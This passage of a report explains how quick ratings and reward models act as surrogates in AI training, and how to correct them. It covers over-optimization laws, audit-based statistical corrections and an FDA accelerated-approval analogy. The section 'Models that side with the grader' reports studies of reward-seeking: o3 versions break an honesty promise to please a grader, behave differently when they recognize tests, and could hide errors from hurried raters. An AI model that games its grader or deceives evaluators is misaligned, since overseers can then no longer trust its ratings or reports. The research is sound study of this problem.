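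Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the true score under reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n sampling, the formula was R(d) = d(α − βd), where R is the gain over the starting model. A larger α means that training initially brings more true improvement, and a larger β means that the surrogate becomes misleading sooner. The researchers thought β mostly reflected responses outside the reward model's range. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

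Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.3, and the surrogate score rises by one point for each unit of d.

| d | KL divergence | Surrogate score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 28 | 0.0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | 35 | −2.3 |

The true score peaks at d ≈ 10.3 and is back to zero at d ≈ 28, where the surrogate score is nearly three times its value at the peak. With this formula, whatever the values of α and β, stopping at half the best distance loses 15 percent of the possible gain, while going to twice that distance loses 39 percent. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

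Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to the reward. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the true score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of pressure. Reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n sampling did, so a limit found with one method doesn't apply to the other. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting its scores, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior considerably. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that ratings are still reliable.

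### Refreshing feedback during training

Developers can collect new ratings partway through training, on the responses the model now writes, and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented case, four stages would raise the true score at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances of the stages add up. Fresh feedback also doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from selection on noise.

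In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this approach on two tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model served as the expert, and a copy of the model being trained served as a cheaper grader. They measured the improvement in the expert's scores as a share of the improvement from training directly on those scores.

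| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cheap grader | 8% | 39% |
| Revise the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrain the grader on fresh expert feedback | 100% with 3 times fewer; about 80% with up to 20 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Revising the grader's instructions helped little after the first round. Once the model had trained against the grader, new instructions generally couldn't restore the grader's original agreement with the expert, contrary to the assumption that each update is as good as a fresh start. Retraining the grader worked much better, particularly when it was trained on the expert's written comments. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores became misleading within 200 training steps of every update. Developers who collect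 considered judgments should therefore ask for reasons as well as scores.

Even with these savings, expert assessments would be expensive. The lighter schedule that fully succeeded with Haiku used 3,000 expert assessments at the start and 1,500 at each update. At the *GDPval* wage cost of $86 per assessment, that would be $258,000 at the start and $129,000 per update. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and human experts may disagree more than an AI model standing in for them.

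They explain why agreement between the grader and the expert should matter. For a small training step,

change in expert score ≈ step size × average covariance of grader and expert scores

where the covariance is among responses to the same prompt. If the two scores tend to rise together, training on one should raise the other. In practice, their correlation fell during training, and sometimes the expert's scores declined while it was still positive. A developer can use a falling correlation as a warning, but a positive one doesn't show that training is still helping.

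### Models that side with the grader

Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Researchers have since found signs that some models take into account what their grader will reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. The two sets gave opposite accounts of what the model's grader rewarded. For example, one set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. If the copies then behaved differently,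 their beliefs about the grader must have influenced their behavior.

In one test, a model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. When the model had read documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing, an early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time and a late version 87 percent. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the rate fell from 24 percent in the early version to 9 percent in the late one. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Results changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, so the late versions weren't simply more inclined to believe whatever they had read.

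This tendency, called reward-seeking, doesn't always produce bad behavior. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a programming task but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Such a model may get high ratings from a careful grader and deserve them, but the same reasoning could lead it to hide errors that a hurried human rater has no time to find.

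Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training examples may not remove reward-seeking. Developers usually correct a misleading surrogate by adding examples where it differs from the real goal. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on those examples too. It may also recognize a test and behave as it thinks the testers want. The prompts used to collect considered judgments should therefore resemble ordinary use.

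The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, not to win users' thumbs-up, so it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is after training on human ratings. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why such traits might spread even if nobody intends to reward them. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how natural selection changes a population. In a small simulation where reward depended only on the quality of a response, a second trait became more common if better responses tended to have it and less common if worse ones did. A trait that no response displayed couldn't spread. Training on quality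 alone could therefore make a model more flattering if its better answers also tend to be more flattering.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a general method for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that help only with a particular kind of programming problem. *Physics of RL* proposes the same effect, based on a simple mathematical model. If this is right, adding new kinds of tasks could remove narrow faults while making reward-seeking more likely.

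### Would better reward models solve the problem?

One might expect over-optimization to disappear as reward models improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models did have a smaller β, and more training data also helped. But Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the benefit of extra data diminishes quickly. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain is roughly

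σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further training doesn't improve true quality and risks making the model worse.

Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only 22 percent if p is 1, and by 41 percent, but from a lower starting point, if p is 0.01. The useful KL divergence increases by 4.6 in both cases.

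Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true endpoint and reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. With error-free labels, a curve based on the square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best true score they reached, while a straight line in M accounted for only about half. A curve based on log M did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. They used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, but did not test the law with human ratings or by training a model.

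Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on pairs of answers. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

These experiments also have a more basic limitation. They measure how well a reward model predicts the labels it learned from, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that those labels may differ from what people really want. If raters prefer flattery, as GPT-4o's users sometimes did, a better reward model will only predict that preference more accurately.

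Training on expert verdicts would reduce this problem, but it also has limits. When Ye and Benton trained directly on their expert's scores, both models eventually began to give responses with too little variety, and the researchers had to stop training by hand. Better reward models may let developers train further, but developers still need to find out how far.

### Finding the validated range

A developer can find the limit by saving the model at several stages of training and collecting considered judgments on each. The stages should include the strongest training the developer intends to use, and preferably a stage beyond it.

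Collecting fresh quick ratings also helps, because the reward model's predictions may no longer match them. Suppose a developer compares each saved version with the starting model and finds these win rates.

| d | Predicted by reward model | Fresh quick ratings | Considered judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 57% | 55% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| 6 | 73% | 69% | 62% |
| 8 | 79% | 70% | 61% |
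| 10 | 84% | 70% | 56% |

The reward model's predicted ratings, the raters' actual quick ratings and considered judgment all rise until d = 6. By d = 8, the reward model predicts higher ratings than real raters give, and fresh ratings could correct it. Between d = 8 and d = 10, quick ratings stay level but considered judgment falls. More quick ratings would miss this decline too, so the developer would have to stop training, ask raters a better question, or train on considered judgments.

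The validated range here extends to d = 6. The developer should report it together with the training method, the reward model, the kinds of prompts and the judging protocol, because changing any of them could move the limit. The report should also state how large a shortfall the data can rule out. The range applies only to similar training. Even then, the developer should leave a margin below the limit, because Ye and Benton found that the point where training became harmful could vary greatly from run to run.

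The developer can miss the turning point with a small sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 62 to 56 percent, the developer would need about 1,050 considered judgments on each version, if the judgments are independent. At $86 per judgment, that would cost about $90,000 per version. With only 100 judgments per version, the developer would miss the fall about six times in seven. Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce the number of judgments needed. To save money, the developer could first test an early, a middle and the final version, then test versions between them only if the results suggest a peak.

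When scores from considered judgment stop rising, the developer should return to the last good version of the model before updating the reward model, because Ye and Benton found that over-optimization is hard to reverse. If the developer picks the version with the highest considered score, part of its lead is probably luck, so a new sample of judgments on different prompts will give a fairer estimate of its quality.

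## Correcting quick ratings with a sample of considered judgments

Developers can still use quick ratings that they know to be misleading. If judges give considered verdicts on a random sample of the rated responses, developers can measure the average error in the ratings and remove it. The corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the considered verdicts alone.

### How the correction works

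In the earlier thumbs-up example, users liked 70 percent of the new version's responses. That predicted 65 percent approval, but the actual rate was 54.5 percent. The residuals that revealed this shortfall can also correct the estimate.

Let f(S) be the old version's average considered judgment at quick rating S, or E[T | S] in statistical notation. Here f is 0.80 for a thumbs-up and 0.30 for a thumbs-down. For ratings on a longer scale, Landesberg and Narayan fit a curve that can't fall as the rating rises.

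The developer replaces each of the new version's quick ratings with its value of f and averages the results. Judges then assess an audit sample, drawn at random from the new version's responses, and the developer adds the average residual:

estimate = average of f(S) over all rated responses + average of T − f(S) over the audit sample

Apart from sampling error, the average residual is −10.5 points, so the estimate is 54.5 percent.

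The estimate stays unbiased even when f is wrong. A random audit sample has, on average, the same f(S) as the full set of responses, so the second term subtracts, on average, any error that f adds to the first. Suppose the developer mixed up the two values and used 0.30 for liked responses and 0.80 for disliked ones. The first term would be 45 percent, the average residual would be +9.5 points, and the total would still be 54.5 percent.

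A bad f does reduce precision. With 500 audited responses, the standard error would be about 2.1 points with the original values and 2.7 with the mixed-up ones. Using the mixed-up values is therefore less precise than ignoring the quick ratings altogether, which would give a standard error of 2.2.

If the developer learns f from the audit sample, f will fit those responses too closely and the residuals will be too small. The usual remedy, cross-fitting, is to divide the sample into parts, learn f from all but one, calculate residuals on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once.

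The audit sample must also represent all the responses the developer wants to describe. An audit of complaints alone, for example, would make the model look worse than it is. Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The developer can treat "no rating" as a third value of S and have judges assess some unrated responses too.

The correction also can't improve on the considered judgments. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, it treats those judgments as correct. If judges had to choose one answer when two were reasonable, the corrected estimate will reflect that forced choice.

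### Prediction-powered inference and the surrogate index

Statisticians developed a version of this method in the 1990s for studies in which some people's outcomes were missing. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a similar method, prediction-powered inference, which uses a machine-learning model's predictions in place of the surrogate. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, showed formally how the two are related. They also showed that converting the predictions with f before correcting them gives the most precise estimate of this kind in large samples, provided the developer can learn f accurately.

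A simpler way to protect against poor predictions is to multiply them by a number λ in both terms. When λ is 0, the quick ratings have no effect, and when it is 1, they count in full. With the best λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from considered judgments alone. But the developer has to estimate λ from the data, so in small samples this is only approximately guaranteed.

Prediction-powered inference requires considered judgments from the population of interest. Economists often lack the equivalent, a measured long-term outcome, because it is still years away. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index for such cases in 2019, and used it to study how a Californian job-training program affected long-term employment. They used past data to estimate how early employment and earnings predicted later results, then compared the average predictions for people who had and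 had not been offered the training.

The surrogate index is therefore the average of f(S) without the residual. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions that must make up for the missing residual. Treatment must be as good as randomly assigned among people with the same background characteristics. Prentice's capture condition must hold among such people. The surrogates must predict the outcome the same way in the past data as in the new experiment.

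In the thumbs-up example, randomly assigning users to versions would satisfy the first assumption, but the capture assumption fails, so a surrogate index would give 65 percent approval. No one could detect the error from the quick ratings alone. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, found that some companies also use "surrogate index" loosely, to mean a short-term effect multiplied by a conversion factor.

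Another method corrects for raters' error rates. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that raters like 80 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, whichever version wrote them. If they like 62 percent of a new version's answers, the share of good answers is

(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70, or 70 percent.

This is correct, whereas f, which was learned from the old version, half of whose answers were good, predicted only 57 percent. But the formula gives the wrong result if the new version's bad answers are more persuasive than the old version's. It can also be imprecise, because dividing by the difference between the two rates magnifies sampling error. When Landesberg and Narayan tested it on about 10,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, its confidence intervals were nine times as wide as those from a calibrated score.

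| Method | Considered judgments of the new version | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | None | Random assignment, capture, and the same relationship as in past data |
| Correction for raters' error rates | None | Raters make the same kinds of error equally often on both versions |
| Residual correction | A random sample | The developer knows each response's chance of selection |

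A developer can make the last condition hold, but the other two methods depend on how people react to a model they haven't yet judged carefully.

### How much precision the quick ratings add

Suppose judges approve about 60 percent of a version's responses, so single verdicts have a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Quick ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with considered judgment, so R² for single responses is 0.25. The developer has 20,000 quick ratings and also has considered judgments on 500 of the same responses.

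From the 500 considered judgments alone, the standard error is 49/√500 = 2.19 points. The correction splits the variance into two parts:

0.25 × 49² / 20,000 + 0.75 × 49² / 500 = 0.03 + 3.60 = 3.63

The square root is 1.91 points, the same precision the developer would get from about 660 considered judgments alone. So the 20,000 quick ratings improve precision as much as about 160 more considered judgments would.

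More ratings would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 500 residuals. Even with unlimited quick ratings, the effective number of considered judgments can't rise by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − R²) = 1 / 0.75 = 1.33.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the same limit as a rule of thumb: predictions reduce the number of expensive labels needed by a fraction of about R². An R² of 0.5 halves the number, and an R² of 0.9 cuts it by up to 90 percent. The paper also explains that no other asymptotically unbiased method can do better with the same predictions.

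The savings shrink when a new version learns to please raters. The correlation in the earlier thumbs-up example fell from 0.50 to 0.32, which lowered the limit from 1.33 to 1.11. The audit still gives an unbiased estimate, but the developer has to rely almost entirely on the considered judgments.

AI raters may not save many human judgments either. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with 68 percent of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, excluding ties. If each side won about half the votes, that agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.37, which would reduce the number of human votes needed by at most 13 percent.

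### Tests of the correction

In their experiment with 4,961 prompts, Landesberg and Narayan also tested the full correction, which they call causal judge evaluation, on five model versions. Both raters were AI models rather than people. They used scores from GPT-4.1 nano as S and verdicts from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as T.

In its best result, the method ordered 99 percent of pairs of versions correctly with expensive verdicts on only 5 percent of the prompts, at about one-fourteenth of the cost of using the expensive judge throughout. Across all sample sizes and shares of expensive labels, it averaged 94 percent, compared with 91 percent for the raw cheap scores. One of the five versions was deliberately unhelpful, so the four of the ten pairs that included it should have been fairly easy to order.

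The confidence intervals improved much more. In 50 repetitions, the 95 percent intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, because they were centered on the wrong value and the thousands of scores made them very narrow. Adding the residual and allowing for uncertainty in f brought coverage to about 95 percent for the ordinary versions. With 1,000 prompts and considered verdicts on 5 percent of them, uncertainty in f accounted for about 90 percent of the total variance, so a developer who treated f as exact would have been far too confident.

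The unhelpful version failed the residual check, with an average residual of −0.31. When a version fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend not reporting a quality score for it until the developer has learned a new f for that version. Adding the residual would correct only the average.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine-translation systems on six datasets in which people had scored every translation. They hid most of the human scores and checked how well automatic scores and a small human sample recovered the true difference between two systems. Intervals based only on scores from a language model contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. After correction with the human sample, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from the human sample alone.

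They also found that giving the two systems different inputs raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11 to 167 percent, depending on the dataset, so developers should give both the same inputs. With the same inputs, how much quick ratings help depends on how well the difference between two quick ratings predicts the difference between two considered ones. Quick ratings that mostly reflect how hard the prompt was may correlate well with considered judgments but help little in comparing the systems.

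In simulations with few human scores, the standard test could too often find differences that weren't there. For small samples, the researchers recommend a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those produced by randomly reversing the signs of the data. Even this work doesn't test quick human ratings, because the scores to be corrected came from software.

### Adding other signals

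Developers can raise R² by adding inputs to f. If raters favor long answers more than careful judges do, f can assign a lower value to a thumbs-up on a long answer than on a short one. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, adding response length raised average ranking accuracy from 92 to 94 percent. A chatbot company could also include whether the user asked the same question again, copied the answer, or came back the next day. If these signals raised R² from 0.25 to 0.40, the limit on the gain would rise from 1.33 to 1.67.

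With a surrogate index, extra signals may determine whether the answer is right at all, whereas in residual correction they affect only precision, because the audit removes any average bias. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that combining many short-term outcomes makes it more plausible that together they capture the treatment's whole long-term effect. But the index can still be wrong, even about the direction of the effect, if something unmeasured influences both the early signals and the later outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time may both use a chatbot more and remain subscribers longer, so an index might overstate how much an update that increases use will help retention.

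A developer also has to estimate the effect of each extra signal from a limited number of considered judgments. With 500 judgments, a developer can estimate the effect of length reasonably well, but would learn little about the effects of every combination of twenty kinds of user behavior.

### Dividing a labeling budget

Before collecting any labels, a developer can calculate how many considered judgments to buy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as a two-stage design, in which every response gets a cheap rating and a random subset also gets a human review. Suppose the developer would need n* reviews without any cheap ratings. With N cheap ratings, Kim's variance formula implies that the number of reviews needed is

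n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)].

As N grows, n falls towards n* × (1 − R²) but never below it. If n* is 500 and R² is 0.25, then 2,000 quick ratings reduce the requirement to 400 considered judgments. Another 18,000 quick ratings lower it only to 378.

At the *GDPval* cost of $86 per judgment, 500 judgments would cost $43,000. If users supply 20,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, the developer needs 378 judgments and saves about $10,500. But if the developer pays raters $1 per rating, the total rises to about $52,500, more than the 500 judgments alone. With 2,000 paid ratings and 400 judgments, the total is $36,400.

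Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best proportion. For ratings that f has already converted, the share of responses that should receive an expensive verdict is

√[(cost of a rating / cost of a judgment) × (1 − R²) / R²].

Here the formula gives √(3/86), or about 19 percent, close to the 400 in 2,000 above. If it gives 1 or more, the quick ratings aren't worth buying. At these prices, that happens only when their correlation with considered judgment is below about 0.11.

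Developers can reduce the number of reviews a little further by reviewing a larger share of some kinds of response than of others. Kim considers 1,000 responses, half of a kind where R² is 0.8 and half of a kind where it is 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 reviews takes at least 94 reviews, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. A plan that reviews 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second gives the same precision but takes more than twice as many reviews. Compared with sampling both kinds at the same rate, the best plan saved at most 12.9 percent of reviews in Kim's examples, and only about 2 percent when the R² values were 0.6 and 0.3.

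When selection rates differ, the developer has to divide each residual by that response's chance of selection. A response with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, because it also represents nine that nobody reviewed. Every response needs some chance of selection, including kinds whose quick ratings seem reliable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested sampling that depended on how uncertain the cheap rater was. To estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, they needed about 40 percent of the budget required with the expensive rater alone. Both raters in that test were AI models. Most of the saving came simply from combining cheap and expensive verdicts. Choosing responses by uncertainty added much only when the researchers kept just the easiest and hardest quarters of the data. The cheap rater's estimates of its own uncertainty were often poor.

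All these plans require an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the correlation is 0.5 in a pilot of 100 responses, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63, so the true saving could be from 11 to 40 percent. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found a way to make such pilots more accurate. They drew 20 random subsets and chose the one in which AI judges agreed with each other about as much as in the full dataset. This needed 32.5 percent fewer human labels than a single random subset to reach the same accuracy. The method reduces the typical error but doesn't guarantee an unbiased result, so it suits a pilot better than the audit itself.

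Developers should also set the sampling plan before looking at the verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on correcting AI evaluations assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A developer who keeps adding judgments until the new version comes out ahead will get a misleading confidence interval from the ordinary formula.

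### Why a corrected average isn't enough for training

A developer needs only the right average to evaluate a version, but has to know which of several responses is better to train a model. Subtracting 10.5 points from every response's score would correct the average in the thumbs-up example but wouldn't change training, because a reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores.

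Learning a new f wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a quarter of liked responses flatter the user, and judges approve 50 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. Judges then approve 80 percent of liked responses overall, so f = 0.80 is right on average. But f gives a liked response the same reward whether or not it flatters. If flattery is the easiest way to get a thumbs-up, training will produce more of it, and approval of liked responses will fall towards 50 percent.

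*Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a surrogate can lead to correct conclusions about average effects but wrong decisions about whom to treat. In one example, a treatment improves both the surrogate and the true outcome for everyone, but the people who gain most on the surrogate gain least on the true outcome.

For example, suppose a company can afford to use a slower version of its chatbot for only half of its prompts. Some feature of the prompts, X, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slower version raises the quick rating by 2 + X points and considered judgment by 2 − X. Subtracting 1 point from every gain in quick ratings brings the average gain to 1.5 points, the same as for considered judgment. But if the company picks the half of the prompts with the largest corrected gains, considered judgment on them rises by only 1.25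 points on average. Picking at random would give 1.5 points, and picking the best half would give 1.75.

A surrogate can guide individual decisions well if it contains the right information. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested rules for deciding whom to treat in order to raise revenue over 18 months. A rule based on a surrogate index did better than the existing policy, but rules that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on that policy. The researchers could check this because they waited for the 18-month results.

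Some researchers have built residual correction into training itself, which is possible because a training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is also an average. One can calculate the loss with cheap labels on all the data, then use a sample with both kinds of label to estimate how much the loss would change with the expensive ones. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to image generators. The method did better than training on uncorrected AI labels, and the gain was largest where those labels differed most from human ones. It was also competitive with training on human labels alone, while using far fewer of them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a related method for language models, including cases where people and AI judges have rated responses from different sources.

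*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) instead corrects the reward model's loss using a model of the labeling errors. This should work well if raters sometimes click the wrong button at random. But if they make more mistakes on flattering answers, a correction that assumes the same error rate for all answers will leave the preference for flattery in place.

Even an unbiased loss is an average over the responses in the dataset, and training may favor responses that are rare there. A random audit will probably miss faults as rare as the invented quotations in the best-of-n example, so the corrected reward model won't learn to penalize them. Developers who train on corrected ratings should audit a larger share of the responses that the reward model scores highest, and check separately whether the residuals average zero for long answers, flattering answers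 and other kinds that training might favor.

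## Provisional trust, confirmation and monitoring

Developers often have to decide whether to rely on quick ratings before they have enough past updates to validate the ratings. Drug regulators have the same problem with new surrogates. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs on incomplete evidence, on condition that the company later tests whether patients benefit.

### Approval before proof

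US law distinguishes surrogate measures "known to predict clinical benefit" from those only "reasonably likely" to predict it. This legal definition appears in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. A drug that improves a measure of the first kind, such as LDL cholesterol, can get ordinary approval, while one that improves a measure of the second kind can get accelerated approval, which the FDA created during the AIDS crisis and reserves for serious diseases.

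Under the statute (govinfo), the FDA can accept evidence from population studies, disease biology and pharmacology that a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict benefit. Doctors had this kind of evidence for suppressing extra heartbeats, so it can't prove that a surrogate predicts benefit. The company must therefore run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or is never run.

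Many companies were slow to finish these trials, and in 2022 Congress tightened the rules. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes the main changes. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report progress every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw approvals faster. An early start matters because patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug without it. In FDA cancer data described in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, confirmation came nearly two years sooner when the trial was already running. Companies with promising drugs may also start their trials earlier, so the early start may not explain the whole difference.

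In its 2026 draft guidance, the FDA still prefers to measure the true clinical endpoint whenever feasible and treats surrogates as an alternative (summarized in Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

### How the approvals turned out

Precision AQ's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* counted 291 accelerated approvals up to December 2025, of which 60 percent had been confirmed, 14 percent had been withdrawn and 26 percent were still open. A year earlier, Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counted 344, with 54 percent confirmed, 13 percent withdrawn and 32 percent open. The earlier count was larger partly because Precision AQ left out vaccines, blood products and gene and cell therapies.

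Confirmation took four years on average. For approvals since 2015 the average is just over three years, partly because the slowest trials from that period haven't finished. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadlines. Withdrawal took five years on average for 23 cancer approvals that had relied on trials with no comparison group.

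Confirmation of a drug's approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite research showing that more than half of accelerated approvals also relied on a surrogate in the confirmatory trial. Of the cancer approvals that the FDA considered confirmed between 1992 and 2017, only 20 percent were for treatments that extended survival. Similarly, a developer who checked thumbs-up ratings only by collecting more of them would not learn whether they matched people's considered judgment.

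The FDA's reversal on Avastin shows how long a failed approval can last. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the cancer's progression, although it had not been shown to extend life. Four confirmatory trials failed to verify a benefit, and in late 2010 the FDA moved to withdraw the approval. The manufacturer appealed, so the withdrawal took effect only in November 2011. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Avastin did not improve overall survival partly because more patients died from the treatment, a harm that measuring tumor growth would not capture.

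The FDA judges each use of a drug separately. It gave Avastin accelerated approval for a brain cancer in 2009 and full approval for that use in 2017, according to the FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* list. Quick human ratings likewise need separate approval for each use.

### Earlier access and its price

Supporters of accelerated approval can point to the first HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukemia. Cheaper trials also let companies develop drugs they might otherwise abandon.

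Naci and colleagues estimated the benefits and costs for patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for people aged 65 and over. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them received cancer drugs for 90 newly approved uses before those approvals were confirmed or withdrawn. By the end of 2022, early access had given them an estimated 76,000 extra years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain.

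Only 45 percent of the patients received a drug for a use in which it had extended survival, and 17 percent received one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures depend on a model that extrapolates from trial results, and they may miss some benefits. In some trials, patients in the comparison group received the new drug once their cancer progressed, which can hide a difference in survival.

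The case for acting early is therefore strongest when a few large successes can outweigh many failures. Releasing a typical chatbot update early offers no comparable benefit, since users can keep using the old version while judges examine the new one. A company can reverse a bad update in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but by then a very large number of people may have used it.

A provisional approval can also set a precedent. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which muscles lack the protein dystrophin. Senior FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10 percent of normal to be reasonably likely to help. Eteplirsen raised it to less than 1 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that the FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. In November 2025 eteplirsen's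 maker published trials of two of its related drugs, which had not significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. Developers should therefore decide, before they see the results, the smallest gain in ratings that would justify a release, and should not treat one release as evidence for the next until considered judgment has confirmed the first.

### What researchers must disclose

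Readers can't judge a surrogate unless researchers tell them it is one. Two checklists from 2024 address this. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers the plan researchers write before a trial, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers the report they write afterwards.

The checklist for reports has 11 items. Researchers must state in the abstract that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They must explain why they used the surrogate, what evidence supports it, and whether that evidence comes from the same kind of treatment, disease and patient. They must also state whether they made the trial large enough to detect the smallest change in the surrogate that would predict a real benefit.

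In the discussion, researchers must consider whether the trial was long and large enough to reveal harms, and say how they plan to check the true endpoint. They must also report whether they told participants that the trial would measure a surrogate. The checklist's example of this is adapted from a protocol, because no published report that did it well could be found.

Researchers can comply with the checklist without having good evidence, because it lets them report that nobody has validated the surrogate. The checklist makes weak evidence visible but doesn't prevent anyone from relying on it.

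An AI developer could publish a similar statement with each release. It might report that a new version won 58 percent of quick comparisons, which stand in for the verdicts accountants reach after checking the tax rules. It would add that quick ratings had predicted those verdicts for 20 past updates to the model's tone, but that it had no such record for updates that add memory, as this one does. It would also give the date by which accountants would finish judging the new version.

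### A procedure for using quick ratings

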